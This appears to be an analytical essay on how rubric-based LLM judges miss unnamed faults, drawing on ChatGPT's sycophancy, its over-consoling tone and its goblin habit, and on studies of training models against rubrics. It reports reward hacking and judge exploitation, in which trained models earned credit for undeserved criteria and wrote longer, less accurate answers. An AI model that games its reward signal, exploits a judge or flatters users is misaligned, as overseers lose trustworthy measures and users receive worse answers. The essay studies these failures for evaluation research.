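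For the GPT-5.3 release, OpenAI introduced a test that uses simulated conversations about mental health and measures the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI reports a score of 1.000 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.985 for its successor. The test was designed to find replies that handle a user's distress badly, not replies that assume distress where there is none, so a model that consoles everybody can get a perfect score.

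Users noticed the faults of tone. OpenAI describes the new model as a direct response to their feedback, though it gives no figures for how many complained or about what. The announcement gives percentages for the reduction in factual errors, such as 26.8% fewer on medical, legal and financial questions when the model could search the web, but for tone it offers only pairs of answers from the two models.

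In one of those pairs, a habit remains after its most recognisable phrase has gone. GPT-5.3 Instant's answer to the dating question no longer includes the remark about not being broken, and OpenAI presents the answer as getting straight to the point. But its first sentence still says that people who struggle with dating in San Francisco don't usually have something wrong with them. A later heading reads "You might not be the problem", and the closing lines include "Not a personal failure". If a developer had turned the original complaint into a criterion forbidding "you're not broken", this answer would have met it.

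The journalist Eric Hal Schwartz reached a similar view in TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'*, after giving both models the same five prompts, several of them everyday remarks or questions. When he wrote that he had burned his toast, GPT-5.2 Instant replied that one burnt slice "does not define your life or your abilities", while GPT-5.3 Instant began by assuring him that it happens to everyone. When he said he had forgotten his reusable shopping bags, the older model told him he was not a terrible person, and the newer one said it was easy to feel a little guilty. The newer model answered a question about a smelly dishwasher more quickly, but it still added soothing asides.

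Schwartz concluded that the new model was better but still had the old habits. He chose only five prompts, of a kind that tends to provoke this behaviour, so his test cannot show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. He also knew which model had written each answer. Still, the test confirms that OpenAI's own sample was not a fluke.

By September 2026, OpenAI had a test for the preachiness that was part of the original complaint. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors, in OpenAI's evaluations, to refuse harmless requests or to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats". Unwanted comfort is a separate habit, so a model could stop lecturing people and still console them.

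### Goblins

The third fault was much less serious and harder to detect. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, ChatGPT's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. A programmer might read, for instance, that a little goblin was hiding in a settings file. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that one such remark could be harmless or even charming. Users at first complained that the model seemed oddly overfamiliar, without singling out the goblins.

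No test result pointed to the problem. OpenAI contrasts this problem with the usual kind of bug, which causes a test score to drop or a training measurement to jump. An answer that calls a software bug a goblin passes all the published tests for GPT-5.1, which covered disallowed content, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and replies to users in distress.

Testing for GPT-5.5, in April 2026, was broader. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses. The company also took recent conversations between users and the previous model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the replies for disallowed content and deceptive behaviour. Ordinary conversations are the right place to look for a verbal habit, but with those labels the software could have missed mentions of goblins, however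 frequent they were.

After the complaints about overfamiliarity, OpenAI checked GPT-5.1 for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins was the first to raise them, and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming, and nobody investigated them further for some months.

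With GPT-5.4, both users and staff saw many more mentions of creatures, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it compared the personalities that users can choose for ChatGPT. The instructions for one of them, "Nerdy", called for playful language and warned against taking oneself too seriously. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its average response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had been following a fashion on the internet, the word should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

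OpenAI then looked at how it had trained the personality. With the help of its coding tool, Codex, staff compared answers the model had written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word, and checked how each reward signal had rated the two groups. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher ratings to the answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

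OpenAI compared answers to the same task, which ruled out the possibility that some tasks simply called for goblins. But answers with goblins may also have been more playful in general, and the signal may have been rewarding the playfulness rather than the word itself. The effect on the model would be much the same, because training makes both more likely. Either way, this is a mild example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure.

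The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, so it did not by itself explain the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The likely explanation is a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, and the model writes more of them. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers as training examples, and the next model learns from them to mention goblins. OpenAI found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were relevant, so a simple count of animal names would have produced false alarms.

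OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5. Employees who tried that model in Codex noticed the goblin references immediately. It was too late to change the training, so the company added a line to the model's Codex instructions forbidding talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

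OpenAI publishes Codex's code, so the public found the ban before OpenAI explained it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, quoting the technology site Ars Technica, reported that the ban appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests that the resulting public discussion prompted OpenAI to publish its explanation.

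As a criterion, the line is fairly well written. It lists the creatures the model was known to overuse, covers unlisted ones too, and makes an exception when a user asks about one, such as a pigeon. But it only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI supplied a command that removes the line for users who want the goblin references back.

### How the three faults differ

| Fault | Position before release | First noticed by | What OpenAI added |
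|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | A written rule, but no release test | Staff testers, who did not name it | A sycophancy score, also used in training |
| Overbearing tone of GPT-5.2 Instant | No published measure of tone | Users | A new model and, later, a test for judgmental caveats |
| Goblins | No test for verbal habits among those published | Users and a safety researcher | Changes to training and a ban in Codex |

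Sycophancy was the easiest of these to turn into a test, because OpenAI had already decided it was a fault and described it. A developer can look for similar omissions by checking, for each rule in a style guide or policy, which criterion would fail an answer that broke it.

Complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant came before anyone had worked out what they had in common. "You're not broken" and "Stop. Take a breath." share no words, but both presuppose that the user is upset. A judge could check a single answer for that assumption, as long as the criterion describes the assumption rather than the phrases.

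Mentioning goblins became a fault only through repetition, so OpenAI had to count words across many answers and compare the totals between models and personalities. It learned which words to count from a person who had noticed a few of them.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a more open-ended search. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it used the model to write new replies to past ChatGPT conversations, then looked through them for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against its developers' intentions. It reported finding none. Such a search could catch a fault that no test covers, but only if the reviewer, human or automated, treats a verbal habit as worth reporting.

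In all three cases people noticed the fault before a test did, but this is partly a selection effect. OpenAI has no reason to publish an explanation when a test catches a fault before release, so these cases can't show how often tests of tone fail. The accounts also come mostly from OpenAI, which decided what to disclose.

People did not reliably catch these faults either. Users in the A/B test liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, but within days of its release there was what Lambert calls a huge backlash. Staff testers had sensed that something was wrong but could not say what. OpenAI's staff counted mentions of goblins in November 2025 but did not find their source until after the release of GPT-5.4, when the next model was already in training.

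## What can a judge detect when no criterion names the fault?

The users and staff who noticed ChatGPT's faults could complain about anything, but a judge using the bank-account rubric gives only six verdicts, and these alone determine the score.

### Sixty-four groups of answers

Each verdict is either "met" or "unmet", so six verdicts can combine in $2^6 = 64$ ways. In general, a rubric with $K$ yes-or-no criteria sorts answers into at most $2^K$ groups. Answers in the same group get the same score, so the score cannot rank them.

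The scores are coarser than the groups because different verdicts can add up to the same total. The weights in the bank-account rubric allow only 13 totals, from 0 to 12.

Suppose an editor fixes the tone of answer B to produce answer C. The editor keeps the steps, the documents and the letter word for word and changes the rest.

> I'm sorry to hear that your father has died. You can close his account in three steps, and there is a letter for the bank below.
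>
> **Steps** (as in answer B)
>
> **Documents** (as in answer B)
>
> **Letter** (as in answer B)
>
> His card shouldn't be used in the meantime. Requirements vary, so it's worth checking with the bank before you send anything.

Answer C expresses sympathy once, makes no claims about the user's feelings and ends after giving the information. The judge marks all six criteria as met for both B and C, so both score 12/12, or 1.00.

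The developer cannot separate the two answers by changing the weights. The difference between their scores is

$$\text{score}(C) - \text{score}(B) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(m_i^C - m_i^B)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $m_i^B$ and $m_i^C$ are the verdicts on criterion $i$ for each answer. The verdicts are identical, so every bracket is zero, whatever the weights are. A cleverer formula has the same problem. The developer could give zero to any answer with wrong steps, or a bonus to answers that meet certain criteria together, but the formula would still receive the same six verdicts for both answers and return the same number. If one model always wrote like answer B and another always wrote like answer C, their averages on such requests would be equal.

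A longer rubric does not necessarily help. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an average of about 26 expert-written criteria for each of 101 research questions. Twenty-six yes-or-no criteria allow 67 million groups, far more than any developer has answers. But a new criterion only splits groups according to the quality it names. Fifty more criteria about wills, identification and types of account would leave answers B and C together, while a single criterion about condescension could separate them. Graded scales fail for the same reason. Three grades for each of the six qualities would allow 729 groups, but answer C is no better than answer B at any of the six.

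The form imposes this limit, however able the judge is. A bereavement counsellor filling in the same six boxes might see at once what was wrong with answer B but would have nowhere to record it.

Patronising answers could still score lower on average if they also tended to have faults that the rubric names. Let $p_i$ be the share of patronising answers that meet criterion $i$, and $q_i$ the share of other answers that meet it. The difference between the two average scores is then

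$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(p_i - q_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the extra sentiment crowds out the list of documents, so that 80% of patronising answers meet the documents criterion, compared with 90% of the others. That criterion has a weight of 2 out of 12, so the difference lowers the patronising answers' average score by about 0.017. But these answers are also likely to express sympathy. If 95% of them meet the condolence criterion, compared with 75% of the others, their average rises by about 0.017, which cancels the loss. With a slightly larger difference in condolence, patronising answers would score higher than the rest.

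These percentages are invented, but the formula applies to any rubric of this form. The score reflects an unnamed fault only to the extent that the fault correlates with named ones, and the correlation can mean that responses with the fault score higher. The correlation can also differ between models, since a model can be both patronising and thorough.

### Judges that go beyond the list

This argument holds only if each verdict depends on its own criterion alone. But the judge reads the whole answer each time, and other qualities of the answer may influence the verdict. Leakage here means that a quality affects a verdict that should not depend on it. With enough leakage, answer B might lose points for its tone after all.

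Leakage can be greatest when the judge itself decides the overall verdict, as in the version Gunjal and colleagues tried with the whole rubric in one prompt. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely such verdicts follow the stated criteria on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests in which a judge compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline model's. The judge rated each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for the subject, and then gave an overall verdict. Its instructions were not to mix the criteria.

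The researchers then tried to predict the overall verdict from the five ratings, using the formula

$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $o$ is the overall verdict, $f_j$ is the rating on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight the judge appears to give that criterion, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the verdict that the ratings don't predict. The researchers also tried a formula with squares and products of the ratings, in case the judges combined them in a more complicated way, but it explained at most four percentage points more of the variation. These are the shares that remained unexplained.

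| Judge | Variation in overall verdicts not explained by the five criteria |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Qualities the criteria don't name may account for part of the unexplained variation, but Feuer and colleagues could not identify the cause. Some of it may be random. The instructions also allowed the judge to weigh the criteria differently for different subjects, and a formula with fixed weights would count those differences as unexplained. The judges also largely ignored conciseness when they reached their overall verdicts, even though it was one of the listed criteria.

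The separate criteria also produced similar rankings. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93, where 1 means exactly the same order. Such high values suggest that a general impression influenced all the ratings, although some correlation is natural because a capable model tends to write answers that are good in several ways. If five yes-or-no verdicts always agreed, they would sort answers into two groups instead of 32. The judges gave all their ratings in one reply, which might encourage similar ratings, but Feuer and colleagues found that rating the criteria one at a time changed the scores a great deal and left the ranking of the models the same.

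If a general impression affects every rating, tone can too, and it may push ratings in the wrong direction. *Style Outweighs Substance*, an earlier paper by Feuer et al., found that LLM judges have strong implicit biases that favor style over factual accuracy and safety. Such a judge might give answer B extra credit for its warmth and polish. Both papers tested judges that are now old, and the figures in the table come from a single benchmark.

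*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines what judges do when the criteria leave the result open. It gives the example of two answers to a question about how to get to campus. One names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. The first answer meets only the first two of the four criteria, and the second meets only the other two. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes the second answer win by the same margin. Without weights, the rubric therefore doesn't determine a winner, and a judge that names one has added a rule that isn't in the rubric.

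To find out how often this happens, Pan and colleagues first gave six open models lists of five comparisons without the answers themselves. Each comparison was marked as equal, won by A or won by B. The researchers told the models to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and explicitly told them not to go by the majority of criteria. All six models were right on all 2,855 lists that had a clear winner or a complete tie. On the 1,345 lists with a conflict, the correct response was that the result was undetermined, but the models named a winner in between 9% and 81% of cases.

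Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the labels A and B. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer both times, and it was always the answer that had won more criteria, even though the instructions had forbidden choosing on that basis. Three models with reasoning switched on made this mistake in only 2 of 9,720 judgements on a similar test.

Reasoning did not solve the problem when the judge had to read actual answers and had no rule for handling conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, named a winner in 176 of 400 such cases, and in 119 of those 176 it did not state the assumption that decided the result. With an explicit rule, it named no winners.

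These rubrics lacked a rule for trade-offs rather than a criterion, so the study does not measure how often judges react to unnamed faults. It does include pairs of answers that, like B and C, meet exactly the same criteria. GPT-6.1-sol correctly declared all such pairs equal, with or without the explicit rule. The test answers were replies to simple tasks such as sums and unit conversions, which left little room for faults of tone. Still, a judge that follows its criteria this closely would also declare B and C equal. The limit of $2^K$ groups therefore applies more exactly as judges get better at following a rubric.

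### Unstated requirements in single verdicts

The bank-account judge has less freedom than the judges in these studies, because it rules on one criterion at a time and the software adds up the results. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on single-criterion judgements like these. Each of its 2,458 items had one criterion, one piece of work by a model, and a label from human annotators for whether the work met the criterion. The work was either a long research report or a complete record of a model using software tools to do a programming task.

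They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the work met and its accuracy on criteria it did not meet. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 94.7%, and the best judge of programming records, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%. The human annotators' own labels averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on programming records when compared with the final agreed labels.

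The researchers read the judges' mistakes and found two main patterns. Sometimes the judge accepted partial evidence as enough, an error that Mahmoud and colleagues also found in medical answers. At other times it added requirements that were not in the criterion, such as a particular wording. Peng and colleagues call this requirement expansion. In one case, a research report described filters that deal with matches to public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as unmet because the report did not explicitly call them a necessary measure. In another case, the criterion required the model to address the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English.

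The DeepSeek case comes closest in this study to a judgement of register. The judge expected the reply to match the user's language, which is a sensible general expectation, although no criterion mentioned it and one contradicted it. A judge could apply an expectation about the tone of condolence messages in the same way. But the benchmark cannot show whether judges do this for tone, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depend on subjective preference.

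What a judge adds also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 was strict about programming, where it often treated optional conditions as compulsory, but lenient about research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. The mistakes of these two models and Gemini overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on programming. A developer who replaced one good judge with another would therefore get different leakage, even if both were similarly accurate overall.

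### A lower score with the wrong explanation

Suppose the judge reacts to the gushing in answer B as a human grader might, by withholding the point for condolence. B's score falls to 11/12 and answer C now wins. The judge has penalized the fault, but only by falsely marking the condolence criterion as unmet.

A judge can report only the qualities and faults that its rubric names. The bank-account rubric doesn't name condescension, so a judge that reacts to it can only show this in its verdict on another criterion. The size of the penalty then depends on which criterion is affected. If the same reaction led the judge to mark the steps as incorrect, answer B would lose 3 points instead of 1 and score 0.75.

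A false verdict can also lead the developer to make things worse. If the developer believes it, the obvious fix is to ask the model for more sympathy. If the developer checks the answer and sees that the judge misapplied a criterion, the obvious fix is a stricter prompt that makes the judge mark such answers as met. That would improve the judge's agreement with human graders but remove the only sign of the fault.

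Peng and colleagues' annotation guidelines told annotators not to add requirements that the criterion does not state, so a judge that showed leakage by objecting to an unlisted fault would lose accuracy on the benchmark. That is the right standard for testing whether a judge applies a criterion correctly, but a developer who chooses the most accurate judge on such a benchmark is choosing one that adds few requirements of its own.

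Majority voting, another common way of making judges more reliable, can hide a weak reaction too. If each call has a probability $p$ of producing a certain verdict, and the calls are independent, the probability that at least two calls out of three will produce it is

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

The first term covers the case where all three calls agree, and the second covers the three ways in which exactly two can. Peng and colleagues use the general version of this formula, for any number of calls, to explain why extra votes soon stop helping. Voting reduces the judge's occasional reactions to an unnamed fault along with its random errors. Suppose the tone of answer B causes the judge to withhold the condolence point in 20% of calls. With a majority of three calls, the fault lowers the score about 10% of the time, and with a majority of nine, about 2%.

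Taking more votes from a judge does not remove its consistent errors. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on one in five of the programming criteria, and its accuracy on those fell from 10.5% with a single vote to zero with nine.

The judge's written reasons can partly make up for this. A rationale for the condolence verdict might mention that the sympathy sounds insincere, and a developer who read it would learn something the score doesn't show. But the software ignores the rationale when it calculates the score, and the judge is asked only to give a reason for its verdict on that criterion. If it marks the condolence as met, it can answer fully by pointing to the words of sympathy. A prompt for open-ended criticism would give the judge more room to mention other faults, but its answer would no longer be limited to the rubric.

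### Naming the fault is not enough

The developer can add a criterion such as "The answer does not patronise the reader". This puts answers B and C into different groups if the judge marks the criterion as unmet for B and met for C. That depends on the judge's ability, and the evidence on criteria of this kind is mixed.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied trade-offs, tested judges in *RUBRICEVAL* on 3,486 verdicts about whether answers had followed instructions. They sorted the criteria into 13 types. One type concerns style and tone, and another concerns whether the model keeps to a role or persona, such as one a company has given its chatbot. Four judges had the following accuracy on these two types:

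| Judge | Style and tone | Role or persona | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 79.4% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.0% | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| o3-mini | 79.0% | 77.6% | 81.4% |

All four judges did worse on persona than on tone, and three did worse on persona than on criteria overall. The paper suggests that there are many borderline cases because it is often unclear what counts as staying in a role. Three of the judges did better on tone than on criteria overall.

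However, this benchmark takes its criteria from the instructions given to the answering model. When an instruction asks for a formal style, the judge can check for it. The bereaved user asked for help with a bank account and did not mention tone, so the judge would have to infer what tone suits someone whose father died on Tuesday. That is arguably closer to a persona criterion, where the judge has to decide how a certain kind of person would speak.

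The accuracy figures come from items that are harder than usual, because the researchers discarded every criterion on which their four labelling models agreed in a first pass. Models produced the labels, with two stronger models deciding the most disputed cases. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample of 160 items, so accuracy differences of a few points between types of criterion may not mean much.

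The format of the judge's task made a larger difference. GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 63.4% when it marked a whole list of criteria at once without giving reasons, and 82.2% when it judged each criterion separately and reasoned before giving a verdict. The choice of judge also mattered less with the second method. When three judges graded the same model's answers, the share of criteria they marked as met ranged from 55% to 80% with the first method and from 62% to 74% with the second.

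Peng and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy when they grouped criteria for judging programming records. Every model they tested did worse once a call contained four or five criteria. On research reports, the effect was small and mixed. Giving a new criterion about tone its own call therefore matters most when the judge has a lot to read.

Tone is one of what Sharma and colleagues call implicit criteria, which cover what a reader expects without asking for it. For example, a good explanation of a medical treatment mentions side effects even if the user didn't ask about them. The experts who wrote the study's rubrics stated each of these expectations as a criterion, so they were implicit only in the user's request. Failures to meet implicit criteria, together with failures to connect information from different sources, made up 45–50% of the failures of the three commercial research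 tools in the study. A rubric that covered only what the user asked for would have missed many of these failures.

Nine experts marked 303 reports from these tools, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On yes-or-no verdicts, agreement ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 in macro F1, a score that gives "met" and "unmet" equal weight and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. When the judges could also mark a criterion as partly met, agreement fell to between 0.53 and 0.57.

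Most of the disagreements concerned implicit criteria, but these criteria are also very common in this benchmark. Once the researchers allowed for the number of criteria of each type, disagreement was slightly more frequent on the use of references and on connecting information. On this evidence, judges are not unusually bad at applying an expectation that the user left unspoken, as long as the rubric states it.

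The wording of a criterion does matter. Sharma and colleagues compared criteria with and without a few short examples in brackets. The examples raised agreement with the experts by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the research tool. When they had a language model rewrite the criteria with extra qualifications and examples, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56. They suspect that the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. A developer who adds a criterion about condescension would therefore do better to write it themselves and keep it short, with an example such as "tells the reader how they must be feeling", which applies to answer B but not answer C.

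## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy an incomplete rubric?

When a developer uses the bank-account rubric only to compare models, leaving out condescension makes the comparison less accurate but doesn't change the models. Training a model on the rubric makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, and a fault that no criterion covers can spread along with them.

A common training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to one request, the judge scores them, and the software compares each score with the rest of the group:

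$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers like answer $i$ more likely if the advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes four answers to the bereaved user: A, B, C, and D, which resembles C but expresses no sympathy. A and D score 11/12, while B and C score 12/12. The mean is 11.5/12 and the standard deviation is 0.5/12, so B and C each have an advantage of +1, while A and D each have an advantage of −1. Training therefore pushes the model towards the patronising answer B as strongly as towards the tactful answer C. If this model finds it easier to get the condolence point by gushing, most of its full-mark answers will resemble B, and it will gush more as training continues.

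Dividing by $\sigma$ makes this worse. If A and D had scored 3/12, the four advantages would not have changed. Training therefore pushes a model that already meets nearly every criterion towards the last point as strongly as it once pushed the model towards correct steps, even if the sentence that earns the point makes the answer worse.

Developers can penalize a model for drifting from how it behaved before this training, but the penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried this on a medical model and found that answer quality recovered only as the model stopped learning.

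*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a paper on expert-written rubrics, gives an example of how a rubric's flaws affect training differently from evaluation. A rubric based only on the literal wording of the request "improve my Spanish" rewards lists of beginner's vocabulary. This misgrades one response in an evaluation, but training on it teaches the model to follow the surface wording of requests in general and pay less attention to their context.

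### Separating judge errors from omissions

To measure the effects of misapplied and missing criteria separately, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in four runs. Two runs used 12,519 medical prompts and two used 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics written by language models.

In each subject, the judge was GPT-4o-mini in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in the other. GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run but is much more accurate. Its verdicts matched those of a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) about 92% of the time. The panel was not used in training.

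To find judge errors, the researchers had the panel score the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated how many of these credits the whole panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

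| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two in three new credits were undeserved. Versions of the trained model with two and four times as many parameters showed a similar rise. A better judge reduced the problem considerably but did not remove it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study judge errors more directly in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They plant known biases in a judge and observe when a model begins to exploit them.

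To find omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel of three models compare answers from the trained and untrained versions of the medical model on 500 prompts, once with the rubrics and once without. If the panel's preference reverses without the rubrics, weak judges cannot be the explanation, because the judges are the same in both comparisons.

### The reversal

The preference reversed when the judges did not use the rubric. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the rubric-based judges preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts, while the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained version on 78.4%. The judges had a preference under both methods on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the rubric-based judges favoured the trained version while the rubric-free judges favoured the untrained one.

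The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved during training, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A bank-account answer that grew this much might cover probate, tax, joint accounts and pensions. Each addition could be relevant to some bereaved person but make the letter harder for this one to find.

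Here too, the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, led to a smaller drop in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even in the best of the four runs, science with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained version won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, collected its answers, and compared the probability the model gave those answers with and without the rubric. A small gap means that the model writes almost as it would with the rubric in its instructions. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and with GPT-4o-mini as judge it identified the point at which training stopped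 helping. But it can't detect a missing criterion, because a model that closed the gap completely would still be writing to the same incomplete rubric.

### Why rubrics list more inclusions than faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the reversal happened because the rubrics mostly describe what an answer should contain. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics by what each one checks. The table shows each type's share of the weight and how often the medical model's answers met criteria of that type before and after training.

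| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All things to include** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Something to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
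| Correctness of the content | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All things to avoid or verify** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% fitted neither group. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer in one stock sentence. "Something to avoid" was the only type of criterion that answers met less often after training.

Over a tenth of these rubrics' weight was for writing style, in criteria such as whether a layperson could understand the language. With training, the model met those criteria slightly more often, but its conciseness rating fell by half.

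Inclusions are easier to list than faults because a person or a model can read a few good answers and write down what they contain. For the bank account, the full list is three steps, three documents and a letter. The possible faults can't all be listed, because an answer could name any of a hundred wrong documents, or be tactless in ways that didn't appear in the answers the rubric's author read. Some faults don't exist until a model develops them. For example, nobody would have thought of a criterion against goblins before ChatGPT began to mention them.

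Criteria that require an answer to include something are also easier to meet than criteria that rule out a fault. An answer can meet "names the documents" with one sentence, but any sentence can break "does not patronise the reader", so the risk grows as the answer gets longer. A rubric that listed only faults would not work either, because an empty answer would avoid them all.

By the same classification, 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is for things to avoid or verify. On HealthBench's questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. The rubrics' better balance cannot explain this smaller effect, though Mahmoud and colleagues say the two are consistent, because the model was not trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges did not see them. A more likely reason is that the model's answers to these questions lengthened less, to 3,444 characters.

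### How far omissions explain the decline

The evidence linking inclusions to worse answers in this study is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. When an answer met more of the inclusion criteria, it tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met, so the model apparently made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

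The study did only one training run in each of the four settings, so it cannot show how much the results would vary between runs. The panel also consists of language models, which may share blind spots with each other and with the training judges. "Rubric-free" is slightly misleading, because the prompt named the five qualities and told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors. It also said that an answer listing many items with several mistakes should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions counted against the trained model's long answers.

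No one rated tone or register either. The closest qualities in the table are conciseness and relevance, but a model can become wordy without becoming patronising. The experiment shows that qualities with little weight in a rubric can decline during training, but it is an inference that tact would decline in the same way.

Two later studies changed the reward and trained models again, which is a better test of cause. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to how the software adds up verdicts. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then scored its answers on held-out HealthBench criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The model's score on these criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians'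 criteria for that case.

The researchers then grouped the training criteria without changing their wording, and gave the model credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. The score on the held-out criteria rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Limiting the length of answers recovered almost none of it.

Omissions could therefore still be a major cause. Before training the model, the same researchers edited its answers to see how the reward would change. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it. Regrouping the criteria cannot fix that omission, so the researchers added clauses to each group stating what would make that group fail.

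They also found that the reversal depends on the subject. These are the shares of comparisons in which two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
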